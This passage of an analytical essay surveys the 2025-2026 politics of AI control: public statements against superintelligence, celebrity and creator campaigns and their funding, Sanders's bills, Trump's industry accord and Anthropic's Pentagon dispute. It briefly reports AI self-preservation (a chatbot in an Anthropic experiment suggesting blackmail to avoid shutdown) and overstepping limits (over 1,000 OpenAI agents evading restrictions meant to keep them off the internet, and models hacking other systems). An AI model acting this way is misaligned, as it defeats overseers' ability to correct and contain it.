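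| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Scientists, royals, actors, clergy, and political figures from left and right | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Nobody named, though scientists and the public must agree | A prohibition, with no body to impose it |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | A coalition that includes the Future of Life Institute | Unions, religious, family and civil society groups, and some public figures | 33 principles, including the 2025 prohibition | "Humanity", with independent overseers and democratic support for major decisions | Legal liability, criminal penalties for executives, review before development, off-switches |
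| Team Human, October 2026 | Team Human, with support from the Center for AI Safety | Online creators and their followers | A global slowdown | Governments acting together, by implication | International agreements, with no terms given |
| "MisAnthropic" statement, November 2026 | Center for AI Safety | Academics, technology executives and campaigners | Reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power | Nobody named, only a company that should not be | None, apart from pressure on its reputation and investors |

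The 2023 statement was signed by people it might have restrained. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among those who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing required little of them, since a company can call a risk a priority and keep training models. None of the three is among the notable signatories Hardin lists for the 2025 statement, which would have stopped work that leading companies openly plan to do.

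The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* and the 2025 statement's site both give their purpose as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures were worried. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on. A senator who privately fears superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of sounding foolish, but may speak up after seeing a former head of the armed forces sign. A short text with famous names suits that purpose, even if it would be useless as a draft law.

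*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is much closer to a programme for government. The organisations listed on its site include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Senator Bernie Sanders also endorsed it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

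The 33 principles, which Sharing4Good's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reproduces in full, cover both technical and political control. Operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly, and developers must not build systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown. The signatories also oppose AI monopolies and want independent overseers with the authority to forbid a project before it starts. Under the principles, major decisions about AI's role in work and civic life need "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree". A law passed by Congress would presumably meet this standard, but an elected president's executive order might not, which would trouble those who, like Leo's critic Daniel McCarthy, want the president to take charge.

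The signatories want no AI system to be able to "autonomously self-improve", and a lot would depend on how regulators read those words. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, accounted for more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Anthropic could reply that its staff still direct the work, so the improvement isn't autonomous. A regulator would then have to decide how much human direction is enough, and the declaration provides no test for that.

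The Team Human campaign, launched on 3 October 2026, makes a less detailed request and reaches more people. Its creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them, according to the Center for AI Safety, though this total must count people who follow several of the channels more than once. They asked their followers to sign a two-sentence text saying that AI is moving faster than "our ability to control it" and calling for a global slowdown through international agreements. The text proposes a political remedy for a problem of technical control, but doesn't specify which systems should slow down, by how much, or who would check. The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to legislators.

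Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the AI companies had asked the US government in July to help build the tools needed to pace AI development. This request was more practical than those of the celebrities and online creators, who didn't ask a particular government to do a particular task. A slowdown needs such tools because a country is unlikely to keep an agreement if it can't tell whether its rivals are keeping it.

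The "MisAnthropic" statement came out on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and want people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, urged investors to think twice.

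In February Anthropic did remove a commitment to pause development on its own if safety measures were inadequate. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that the company tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly favouring stronger oversight. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the letter is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, but it had earlier said that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself.

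Exame explains that Anthropic's legal form obliges its directors to balance profit against a public mission, and that an independent trust can elect most of the board even now that the company has public shareholders. This might stop investors from pushing safety aside. But it gives the public no vote, so it would not satisfy anyone who shares Pope Leo's complaint about a few people choosing the values.

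More than 1,000 people have signed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, a leading voice of accelerationism, the movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Verdon and Tegmark can agree that Anthropic should not have so much power while disagreeing about nearly everything that should happen next. Despite the statement, Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion.

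### Joseph Gordon-Levitt's argument

Most celebrity signatories have offered only a sentence or two, but the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt has given speeches, interviews and testimony that together perform all four functions in Entman's definition of a frame.

At a Utah conference in December 2025, Joseph Gordon-Levitt criticised Meta's chatbots for a "synthetic intimacy" meant to hook young users. He cited a leaked company document that permitted the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, according to KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt shares fears about AI at Utah conference* (2025). He also compares the algorithms in AI toys to slot machines, according to Fortune (2025). By October 2026 his concerns had broadened from children to include the decline of democracy and of human empathy.

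Joseph Gordon-Levitt blames the companies' business model. He said at the Sundance film festival that AI firms have copied social media: "Hook you, keep you, serve you ads" (No Film School's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Breaks Down Why AI’s Current Model Fails Creators*). He calls these businesses "amoral", but has said repeatedly that the technology itself excites him. "We shouldn't be scared of an AI," he told the New York Times. "We should be concerned about the people building AI" (quoted in TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models*).

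He looks to law and elections for a remedy. He told TIME that private companies can't be the ones deciding how AI develops, and Business Today summarized him as saying that people must become advocates as well as customers. At a TIME dinner for influential people in AI, he told the guests to vote out representatives without strong positions on regulation, "because they're probably taking money from some of the guys in this room". The novelist Andrea Bartz, who described the evening in the Los Angeles Times, wrote that her table cheered while most of the room stared.

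The contrast between customers and voters is the best part of Gordon-Levitt's argument. Customers can choose between the products on sale but have little say in what a company builds next. Someone who never uses a chatbot may still lose a job to one, and can't protest by canceling a subscription. A vote gives that person at least some influence. However, Americans elect only American legislators, and they vote on many issues at once. Lenz found that supporters often adopt a politician's position but then give it little weight when they vote, which suggests that agreeing with Gordon-Levitt may not change many votes.

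He has also backed specific bills. In Utah, he spoke in favor of one that would require AI companies to publish child protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments, and to report safety incidents to a state office. It would also bar them from lying about risks and protect whistleblowers. A committee of the state's House of Representatives voted unanimously to advance it, according to The Daily Dot's *This is what we want*. He told the committee that more laws govern making and selling a sandwich than govern AI.

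Support for this frame may not extend to regulating how AI is developed. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, agreed that the state should intervene when a company offers children a sexualised chatbot, but said that government "should not be regulating the development of AI". Many parents might feel the same way. A campaign about children can win rules on how companies use their models but still leave them free to decide which models to build, which is the decision the 2025 statement is about.

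Gordon-Levitt gave an unusual reason for backing that statement. He asked why companies could not build separate tools for curing diseases and for national security, and answered that a single product that does everything would make more money. In TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development*, he said this product would imitate a friend or lover, seduce children and undermine democracy, and that this is what companies mean by superintelligence. But the statement's prohibition depends on how capable a system is, so it would cover a superintelligence that never showed an advertisement but not an addictive chatbot of modest ability.

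Gordon-Levitt also says little about technical control. His focus on the people building AI seems to imply that better people, or the same people under better laws, would remove the danger. Russell and Bengio worry that even well-meaning developers could lose control of a system they don't understand. Gordon-Levitt knows of this concern, since he recommends both men to his audience and says there is "real validity" to fears of extinction, but he thinks that reducing the subject to one frightening soundbite misses most of it. His claim that AI is "nothing but" recombined human data doesn't address the concern, because people can know where a system's abilities came from without knowing whether they can stop it.

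In March 2026 the UN named Joseph Gordon-Levitt its first Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance (Combs (2026), *UN appoints actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt to new AI and tech role*). The UN's Internet Governance Forum, which hosts discussions but makes no binding rules, chose him. The role gives him a platform but no power over companies or governments. His task is to explain complicated policy debates to the public, according to Swissinfo's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt, primer defensor de ONU para gobernanza digital centrada en personas*. In a July video message to a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva, he asked for policies that are effective, enforceable and fair (United Nations, *Message by Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance* (2026)).

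### The Creators Coalition on AI

Gordon-Levitt also co-founded the Creators Coalition on AI, which he announced in December 2025. He credits the film director Daniel Kwan with starting it. The founders, 18 well-known people in Hollywood, had spent more than six months talking to unions, studios and agencies, according to downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam*. Their supporters include Cate Blanchett, Margot Robbie and Octavia Spencer.

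In HITRECORD's *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI*, Gordon-Levitt says that all creators face the same threat from unethical business practices, "not from generative AI as a technology." He proposes resisting these practices through public pressure, collective action, possibly lawsuits and eventually legislation. McCarty reports in *Who's Leading the Charge of Hollywood Stars Fighting Back on AI?* that the coalition wants shared standards for using AI in entertainment and has said it is not fully rejecting AI.

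People who build AI can also hold that position. Ben Affleck founded InterPositive, a company that trains a model on a production's own footage to help with relighting, visual effects and other work after filming. He sold it to Netflix in March 2026 for a reported $587 million and became a senior adviser at Netflix. He has since joined the coalition, according to TIME's *Ben Affleck* (2026). The actor Natasha Lyonne, another supporter, co-founded an AI film company and objects to firms that train on other people's work without permission. She told a conference that she didn't think it was right to "rob freely under the auspices of acceleration or China" (Fortune (2025)).

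Affleck and Lyonne are being consistent, because a model that a film crew trains on its own footage raises few of the problems of one trained on everyone's films without payment, and the crew decides how to use it. But Affleck's involvement shows how narrow the coalition's demand is. Its members want a say in how AI enters their industry, and a studio and a union could settle that without affecting whether Anthropic or OpenAI builds a superintelligence.

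### How campaigners recruit famous people, and who pays

Advocacy groups spent about a decade trying to persuade universities, governments and AI companies that AI might cause a catastrophe. Wealthy technology donors gave hundreds of millions of dollars to that effort, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, before the groups turned to a mass audience. ControlAI, a British non-profit, explains the change with its own figures. The videos on its YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration with a creator reached 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow reached 1.8 million.

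Organisations fund this work in several ways. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects through an accelerator that planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks and requires that 60 percent of what they make in that time be about AI's effects on society. The Center for AI Safety backed a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes, and in October 2026 it co-hosted an invitation-only retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators, philanthropists and media executives. Bartz attended another retreat on the Californian coast, which the philanthropic firm Omidyar Network and the non-profit Pathos Labs ran for about 40 writers, film-makers and organisers.

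These payments are for videos, songs and events, and are not evidence that anyone paid celebrities to sign a statement. The Center for AI Safety has described its help for Team Human only as "support", without giving a sum or saying whether the creators received any of it. These details matter to viewers, who will judge a creator's sincerity partly by who is paying.

A sponsored post may not reflect its creator's own opinion. Hank Green of SciShow made a paid post with ControlAI, yet told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wanted to expose his viewers to a range of opinions, and he has also interviewed critics of the AI companies' hype without sponsorship.

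Creators also learn what attracts an audience. Drew Spartz, whose channel Species took part in Team Human, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's research paper. The video then reached 10 million views. The new title was a choice of emphasis, like the Halden headlines. It caught people's attention, but only an experiment could show whether it changed their opinions.

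Critics in the industry call this network the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a phrase from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. They say it stirs up fear and promotes regulation that would help Anthropic. The movement's biggest donors include two early investors in the company, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. The Center for AI Safety makes a related complaint from the other side of the debate, writing that Anthropic's leaders are "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety groups and that this discourages criticism. "Sole" seems overstated given donors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn, but a group that hopes for a grant has a reason not to criticize the donor's company. The industry also funds persuasion through political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump.

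### Expertise, vagueness and self-interest

Prince Harry has no training in computer science, and critics worry that audiences will mistake fame for knowledge. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. Gordon-Levitt himself told the New York Times, "Don't listen to an actor," and recommended Russell, Bengio and people who work on AI safety. He said that listening to him is "a shortcut" for those who won't read them.

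A celebrity endorsement is close to the definition of an elite cue, a shortcut people use to form opinions, and it is useful only if it leads them to a sound position. The 2025 statement on superintelligence does fairly well by this standard. The AI researchers Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, and it doesn't claim that disaster is imminent. It would make companies wait until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe, so disagreement among experts is a reason to keep the ban. Whether companies should have to wait is a moral question about who bears the risk, which actors have as much right to answer as engineers do.

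The expertise objection weakens the statement against Anthropic more, because whether a company is safe is largely a factual question. Sheldon Glashow's Nobel Prize in physics doesn't qualify him to judge Anthropic's safeguards. Oliver Hart's prize in economics is more relevant than it looks, because he studied who should have control in situations a contract doesn't cover. Igor Babuschkin knows how an AI company works, but he co-founded xAI, a competitor.

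Vagueness is a more serious problem for the 2025 statement, partly because "superintelligence" has two definitions. The press release defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the statement's site defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed everyone at mathematics, programming and law but was very bad at running a kindergarten might well meet only the first definition. Developers also can't be certain what a model will be able to do before they train it, so legislators would have to set a limit that applies before training, perhaps on the amount of computing power.

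Signatories can fairly reply that a one-sentence petition isn't the place to set out an inspection regime, though this defense was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The early campaigns against nuclear weapons did not specify how to count warheads either. If the aim is to show legislators that concern is widespread, extra detail would only drive away signatories who disagree about it. But by October 2026 the Pro-Human coalition had already shown that unions and conservative family groups could agree on criminal penalties and independent oversight, and Team Human still asked only for "international agreements".

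Vagueness also hides how much power a ban would require. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile commentary on the November statement, argues that Anthropic and its critics both want a central authority to decide everyone's future. It cites another campaign group's proposal for an international agreement under which officials would gather AI chips into declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research. The commentary treats the November signatories as a faction that wants to shut AI down, which can't be true of Verdon. It is right, though, that somebody would have to enforce a ban, and people who signed for "a prohibition" have not thereby agreed to that much surveillance. The commentary is less convincing when it assumes that ordinary people have the power now, since most of them have no say in what the leading companies train.

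The last objection is that artists are defending their own incomes, and often they openly are. In January 2026 hundreds of American creators signed a declaration, "Stealing Isn't Innovation", demanding that AI companies get licences for the work they train on (Complete Music Update, 2026). Bartz was a lead plaintiff in a class action against Anthropic that won what she calls the largest copyright recovery in history, and she has a thriller about AI coming out. Gordon-Levitt founded a company for online creative work, has argued in several articles that AI firms should pay people for training data, and is due to direct a thriller about AI, according to his United Nations biography (2026).

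An interest in the outcome doesn't make an argument wrong, and the companies have far more money at stake than any novelist. Much of what Gordon-Levitt asks for, including the Utah bill, would not pay him anything. The objection is more useful as a warning about which problem artists choose to stress. Licensing would settle who gets paid, which could matter a great deal to a working musician, but it would leave open who decides what the companies train next.

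## Politicians, commentators and investors on state, company and public control

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, wants the American public to decide what AI companies build next. To that end, he introduced a bill in June 2026 that would give the government half of each of the largest AI companies, and in September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed another that would ban superintelligence.

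### Sanders on ownership and a ban

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the public has a claim on AI because companies trained their models on the books, songs, code and conversations of generations, mostly without permission or payment. Pope Leo treats data as a shared good for similar reasons but leaves the arrangements open. Sanders proposes a one-time tax of 50 percent, which companies would pay in shares to a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like the one Norway built from its oil revenue. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue. Seven commissioners, whom the president would nominate and the Senate confirm, would oversee the fund. Sanders expects it to receive about $7 trillion in shares, according to Common Dreams'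 *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*.

The shares would carry votes, and the government would get as many board seats as the other owners, so it could block decisions but not impose them. At Halden AI, five government directors would join the existing five. They could stop the release of the hospital-hacking model, but they couldn't make the company build a safer one.

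Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) adds that executives who predict their products will wreck millions of livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, disagrees, arguing that all inventors draw on earlier work and that influence does not create ownership. This is a good reply to the argument about training data, since that argument would also entitle the public to half of every publishing house. It doesn't address Sanders's second argument, that a technology which changes everyone's life should not be left to a few billionaires, but that argument supports regulation just as well as public ownership.

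Other critics are more worried about power than property. The New York Post has accused Sanders of tyranny, and the Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* makes nearly the same charge in its headline. Mises Wire, another libertarian outlet, warns that a state that owned AI companies could freely collect their users' information, and that Sanders's supporters would not always be in government. This seems to me the most serious objection to the plan, because if the fund had existed in 2026, Donald Trump would have nominated the people casting its votes.

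Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, uses the same word against the companies in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), which accuses them of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. That accusation is a fair answer to anyone who thinks no one holds unaccountable power now, but it doesn't reduce the risk posed by the fund's commissioners. Legislators could reduce that risk, for example by barring the fund from user data and giving commissioners long, staggered terms.

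Sanders also wants to stop the construction of new data centres until safeguards exist. Perticone, in *Bernie Sanders Has His Eye on AI*, points out that this would cut the value of the companies the public would own, and writes that Sanders seemed "a bit stumped" when asked how the bills fit together. The conflict would get worse with time because Sanders wants the fund to send people money, and voters who receive a cheque from AI profits have a reason to oppose slowing AI down. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's worry about billionaires deciding everything but think there are better ways to achieve his goals. They have long argued for AI models that public bodies build and run.

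Reactions to Sanders's public ownership plan didn't follow party lines. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, opposed the plan but conceded that it appealed even to conservatives, while Trump hinted that he liked the idea of government stakes. The broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence but called public ownership Sanders's worst idea ever, according to Blaze Media's *Bernie Sanders drops radical new AI plan*.

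By September, Sanders had turned from political control to technical control. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) opens with messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another during the summer, when more than 1,000 of them got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. Sanders then quotes the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called AI systems "unpredictable and difficult to control", and Elon Musk of xAI had said humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years. Sanders argues that if the people building the technology admit this, it is irresponsible to let them make it more powerful.

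A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and halt work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff.

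The weak point of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is its definition, which includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It doesn't specify which humans, so a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale, which do professional work in mathematics, programming and law, are illegal. The conservative site Townhall, in *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026), is right that the wording is very broad for a law that could send people to prison for 20 years, though it goes too far in suggesting that the ban could reach the software in ordinary smartphones.

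Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a more careful conservative criticism, accepts that the dangers "deserve to be taken seriously" but objects that political appointees would decide which AI systems may go ahead. Sanders could reply that political appointees already oversee nuclear reactors and new medicines. But those regulators don't supervise products that answer people's questions about politics.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, and Common Dreams reports that Sanders has asked the new majority to pass a pause and a ban. The legislation would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

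### Trump, China and the September accord

On Saturday 19 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of AI, and Altman and Musk backed him. Trump replied in a series of posts on Monday 21 September. He wrote that AI taking over the world was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*.

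Trump opposes calls to restrict AI. AI has accounted for a large share of American economic growth in his second term, the United States is ahead, and he thinks only China would gain if Americans slowed down. He also says the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over the companies (Ynetnews' *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*). On this view, an elected president can use existing law faster than Congress can write a new one, and voters can replace the president if it goes badly. This is a coherent answer to who should have political control, but it makes everyone depend on one person's judgement about whether there is any danger.

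The China argument resembles Peter Thiel's complaint about the Pope, and Trump doesn't seem entirely comfortable with it. He said President Xi had announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, but according to Ynetnews he also said he was "not happy about it" and hoped Xi would change his mind. He would have little reason to hope for that if the danger were a hoax. NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity* notes that China's minister of state security had warned a day earlier that AI endangers his country's national security. Both governments may want limits but not trust each other to keep them. Altman answered that competition should never justify recklessness, and that companies need the government's help with international coordination.

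Some commentators called the warnings about AI a hoax. The New York Sun's *The AI Armageddon, Like the Climate Hoax, Is an Election-Year Democratic Ruse* presents them as a partisan tactic, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that Musk, a former Trump ally, was among those giving them. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative who favours limited government and free markets shares Sanders's alarm, and describes the real divide as one between citizens and "the systems built to control them".

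Eight days after the hoax posts, Trump signed a document with the AI companies about preventing some of the things they had warned of. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI committed themselves to four layers of checks. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out, each company should:

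- monitor what its models can do, and make sure they don't hack into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that the monitoring works;
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive all these reports and see that someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation in response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. Self-policing has advantages, because the companies understand their systems better than any official does and could begin at once, whereas Congress has struggled to agree on much weaker measures. The signatories also wrote that it may later make sense to turn the steps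 into law.

But the accord creates no legal duty, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. Halden's directors could sign it, choose their own auditor and release the hospital-hacking model the next day. At best the four layers improve technical control, and they don't change who holds political control. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump. In December the White House added dates, and the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month.

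On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the White House's explanation that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence and increasingly "amplify human ingenuity". The new name is flattering, but campaigners already use "superintelligence" for a future system that they say nobody should build yet. If the government uses the same word for all AI, including spam filters, a call to ban superintelligence sounds like a call to ban all AI. It is unclear whether Trump intended this, but pollsters will now have to define the word whenever they use it.

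### Bannon, Hall and Obama

Steve Bannon, who signed the 2025 statement, thinks Trump has sided with the wrong people. On his programme *War Room*, he portrays technology companies as oligarchs who want to replace American workers while escaping the law. He fought Republican attempts to stop states from regulating AI, calling them an "amnesty" for the industry, and blamed Sacks for misleading the president about them. In 2025 he told his audience that a nail salon in Washington faces more rules than the makers of the most dangerous technology in history. Casar and Joseph Gordon-Levitt make similar comparisons, using a food truck and a sandwich respectively.

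Bannon and Sanders therefore agree almost entirely on the problem, its cause and the moral judgement, but they differ over the remedy. As a populist who distrusts federal officials, Bannon would be reluctant to hand them half an industry. His defence of state laws is consistent with that distrust. State laws can protect children and workers, but no single state can do much about a model trained elsewhere.

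Wynton Hall, who works for the conservative site Breitbart, warns conservatives in his book *Code Red* (2026) that whoever controls AI also controls its political slant. People increasingly ask chatbots what happened, what a law means and whom to believe, and they can't see the choices that shaped the answers. In 2024 the researcher David Rozado gave 24 models a set of political orientation tests and found that most answered left of centre. Such tests are a poor guide to what a chatbot tells a real user, and the models have changed since, but the concern applies to a slant in either direction.

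Deciding who should correct it is difficult. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only "ideologically neutral" models, which made his officials the judges of neutrality. A Democratic administration could use the same power to reach opposite conclusions. Hall's worry is therefore a reason to distrust a government owner as well as a company, and perhaps to want several competing models instead of a single approved one.

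Barack Obama has said less about AI than any of these men, and in milder terms. In a 2016 interview with *Wired*, he favoured a light touch while the technology was young and more government involvement as it matured. He also argued that if people wanted AI to reflect the values of a diverse community, the government would have to help pay for it. Private investors have since paid for nearly all the leading models, so the public never got that influence. In a May 2025 post, he shared articles about AI's effect on jobs and called for a public discussion of how to maximise the benefits and limit the harms. Many Democrats trust Obama, and the post may well have persuaded some of them that AI matters, but he took no position in it on who should control the technology.

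### Company leaders and the charge of regulatory capture

The heads of AI companies are also public figures, and they have a large stake in this debate. In September Amodei wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Babel's *Trump called fears about the development of AI a hoax* summarises his proposals: independent experts should review the most powerful models, and democracies should adopt common safety standards and then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

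Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November and was more specific. He asked for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry has so much influence over its regulators that the rules protect it instead of the public. Vice President JD Vance had already said that companies begging for regulation felt like "a Trojan horse".

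Sacks's suspicion is reasonable. A company worth a trillion dollars can afford evaluators and lawyers that a start-up can't, and officials who know little about AI will tend to rely on the companies for advice. But Trump had earlier complained that the same rules would ruin Anthropic, which contradicts Sacks's view that they would entrench it. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

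The case for regulatory capture is stronger for some rules than for others. Requiring expensive tests of every company would favour the big ones. The waiting period would mostly hurt them, because it applies to whoever has the strongest model and gives rivals time to catch up. A power to block training would also hurt the leaders, unless they had friends in the agency that used it. Amodei's plan covers only frontier companies, which weakens the case for capture but doesn't remove it. Given the accusations about Anthropic's conduct in California and New York, its lobbying on the details when Congress drafts a bill will be better evidence than its chief executive's essays.

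### Who gains when superintelligence seems inevitable

In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, the digital humanities scholar James O'Sullivan argued that predictions of superintelligence help to concentrate power in the hands of those who make them. If people believe its arrival is inevitable, he argued, they no longer need to ask whether companies should build it, only who should build it and how, and the builders seem best placed to answer. He added that the public then pays less attention to surveillance, poor working conditions and other harms that AI causes now.

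A cruder version of the argument is that companies use fear to sell AI. Townhall says that executives who call their product a threat to civilisation are telling customers how powerful it is. From the left, Common Dreams' *An AI Smarter Than the Humans Running Things Now?* observes that companies were admitting to hacks by their own models just as they were seeking investors, and concludes that the fear "has been monetized". According to Basu, Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, however, so the prospectus is weak evidence for the argument. The hacks also happened, regardless of their effect on the share price, and Townhall's reassurance that today's systems are not autonomous agents was already out of date when it appeared.

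O'Sullivan's version is harder to dismiss, but the events of 2026 count against part of it. A company that wanted only to increase its own power would presumably have settled for the accord, which requires little of it and leaves it in charge, but Amodei asked for a government veto over his company's training runs. The warnings also don't always serve the executives who give them, since Sanders used their own words to argue for prison sentences.

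The same events support O'Sullivan in another respect. Amodei wants to pace development but opposes a general pause, so the proposal assumes that companies like his will keep building. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". He also urged the industry to question whether superintelligence was inevitable and to take actions "meaningfully different" from the default path, but did not say which actions. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang had not suggested that Meta stop or that a government stop it. Common Dreams reports that Fithian wants the public debate to stop "taking its cues from the AI industry". His complaint is fair, and it applies to critics too, since even Sanders's case for a ban relies on what company leaders say about their own products.

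Politicians can also argue that AI development is inevitable without mentioning danger. Trump thinks the warnings are a hoax and still treats the race as one the United States has to run. The effect O'Sullivan identified is real, but it comes more from the claim that nobody can stop the race than from the claim that AI is dangerous. People who believe the danger is real and that governments can still prevent it have no reason to hand control to the companies.

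### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over military use tested most of these positions in early 2026. The Defense Department was using Claude, Anthropic's model, on classified networks under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Amodei refused in February. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure designed mainly for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits.

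Nobody disputed these events much, but people told two stories about them.

| | A firm defying elected authority | A limit on state power |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A supplier claims a veto over lawful military decisions | The state could watch its citizens, or kill, with no person deciding |
| Cause | Executives who put their own politics first | Laws that legislators wrote before such AI existed |
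| Moral judgement | Nobody elected Amodei | Some uses are wrong even if they are legal |
| Remedy | Accept any lawful use, or lose the government's business | Let companies refuse, and let courts protect them |

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should be in charge of the military. The question is powerful because few people would want a missile manufacturer to approve each target. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, instead described the government's response as an attempt to destroy a company. The singer Katy Perry posted a picture of her new Claude subscription with a heart drawn around it, and the app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart.

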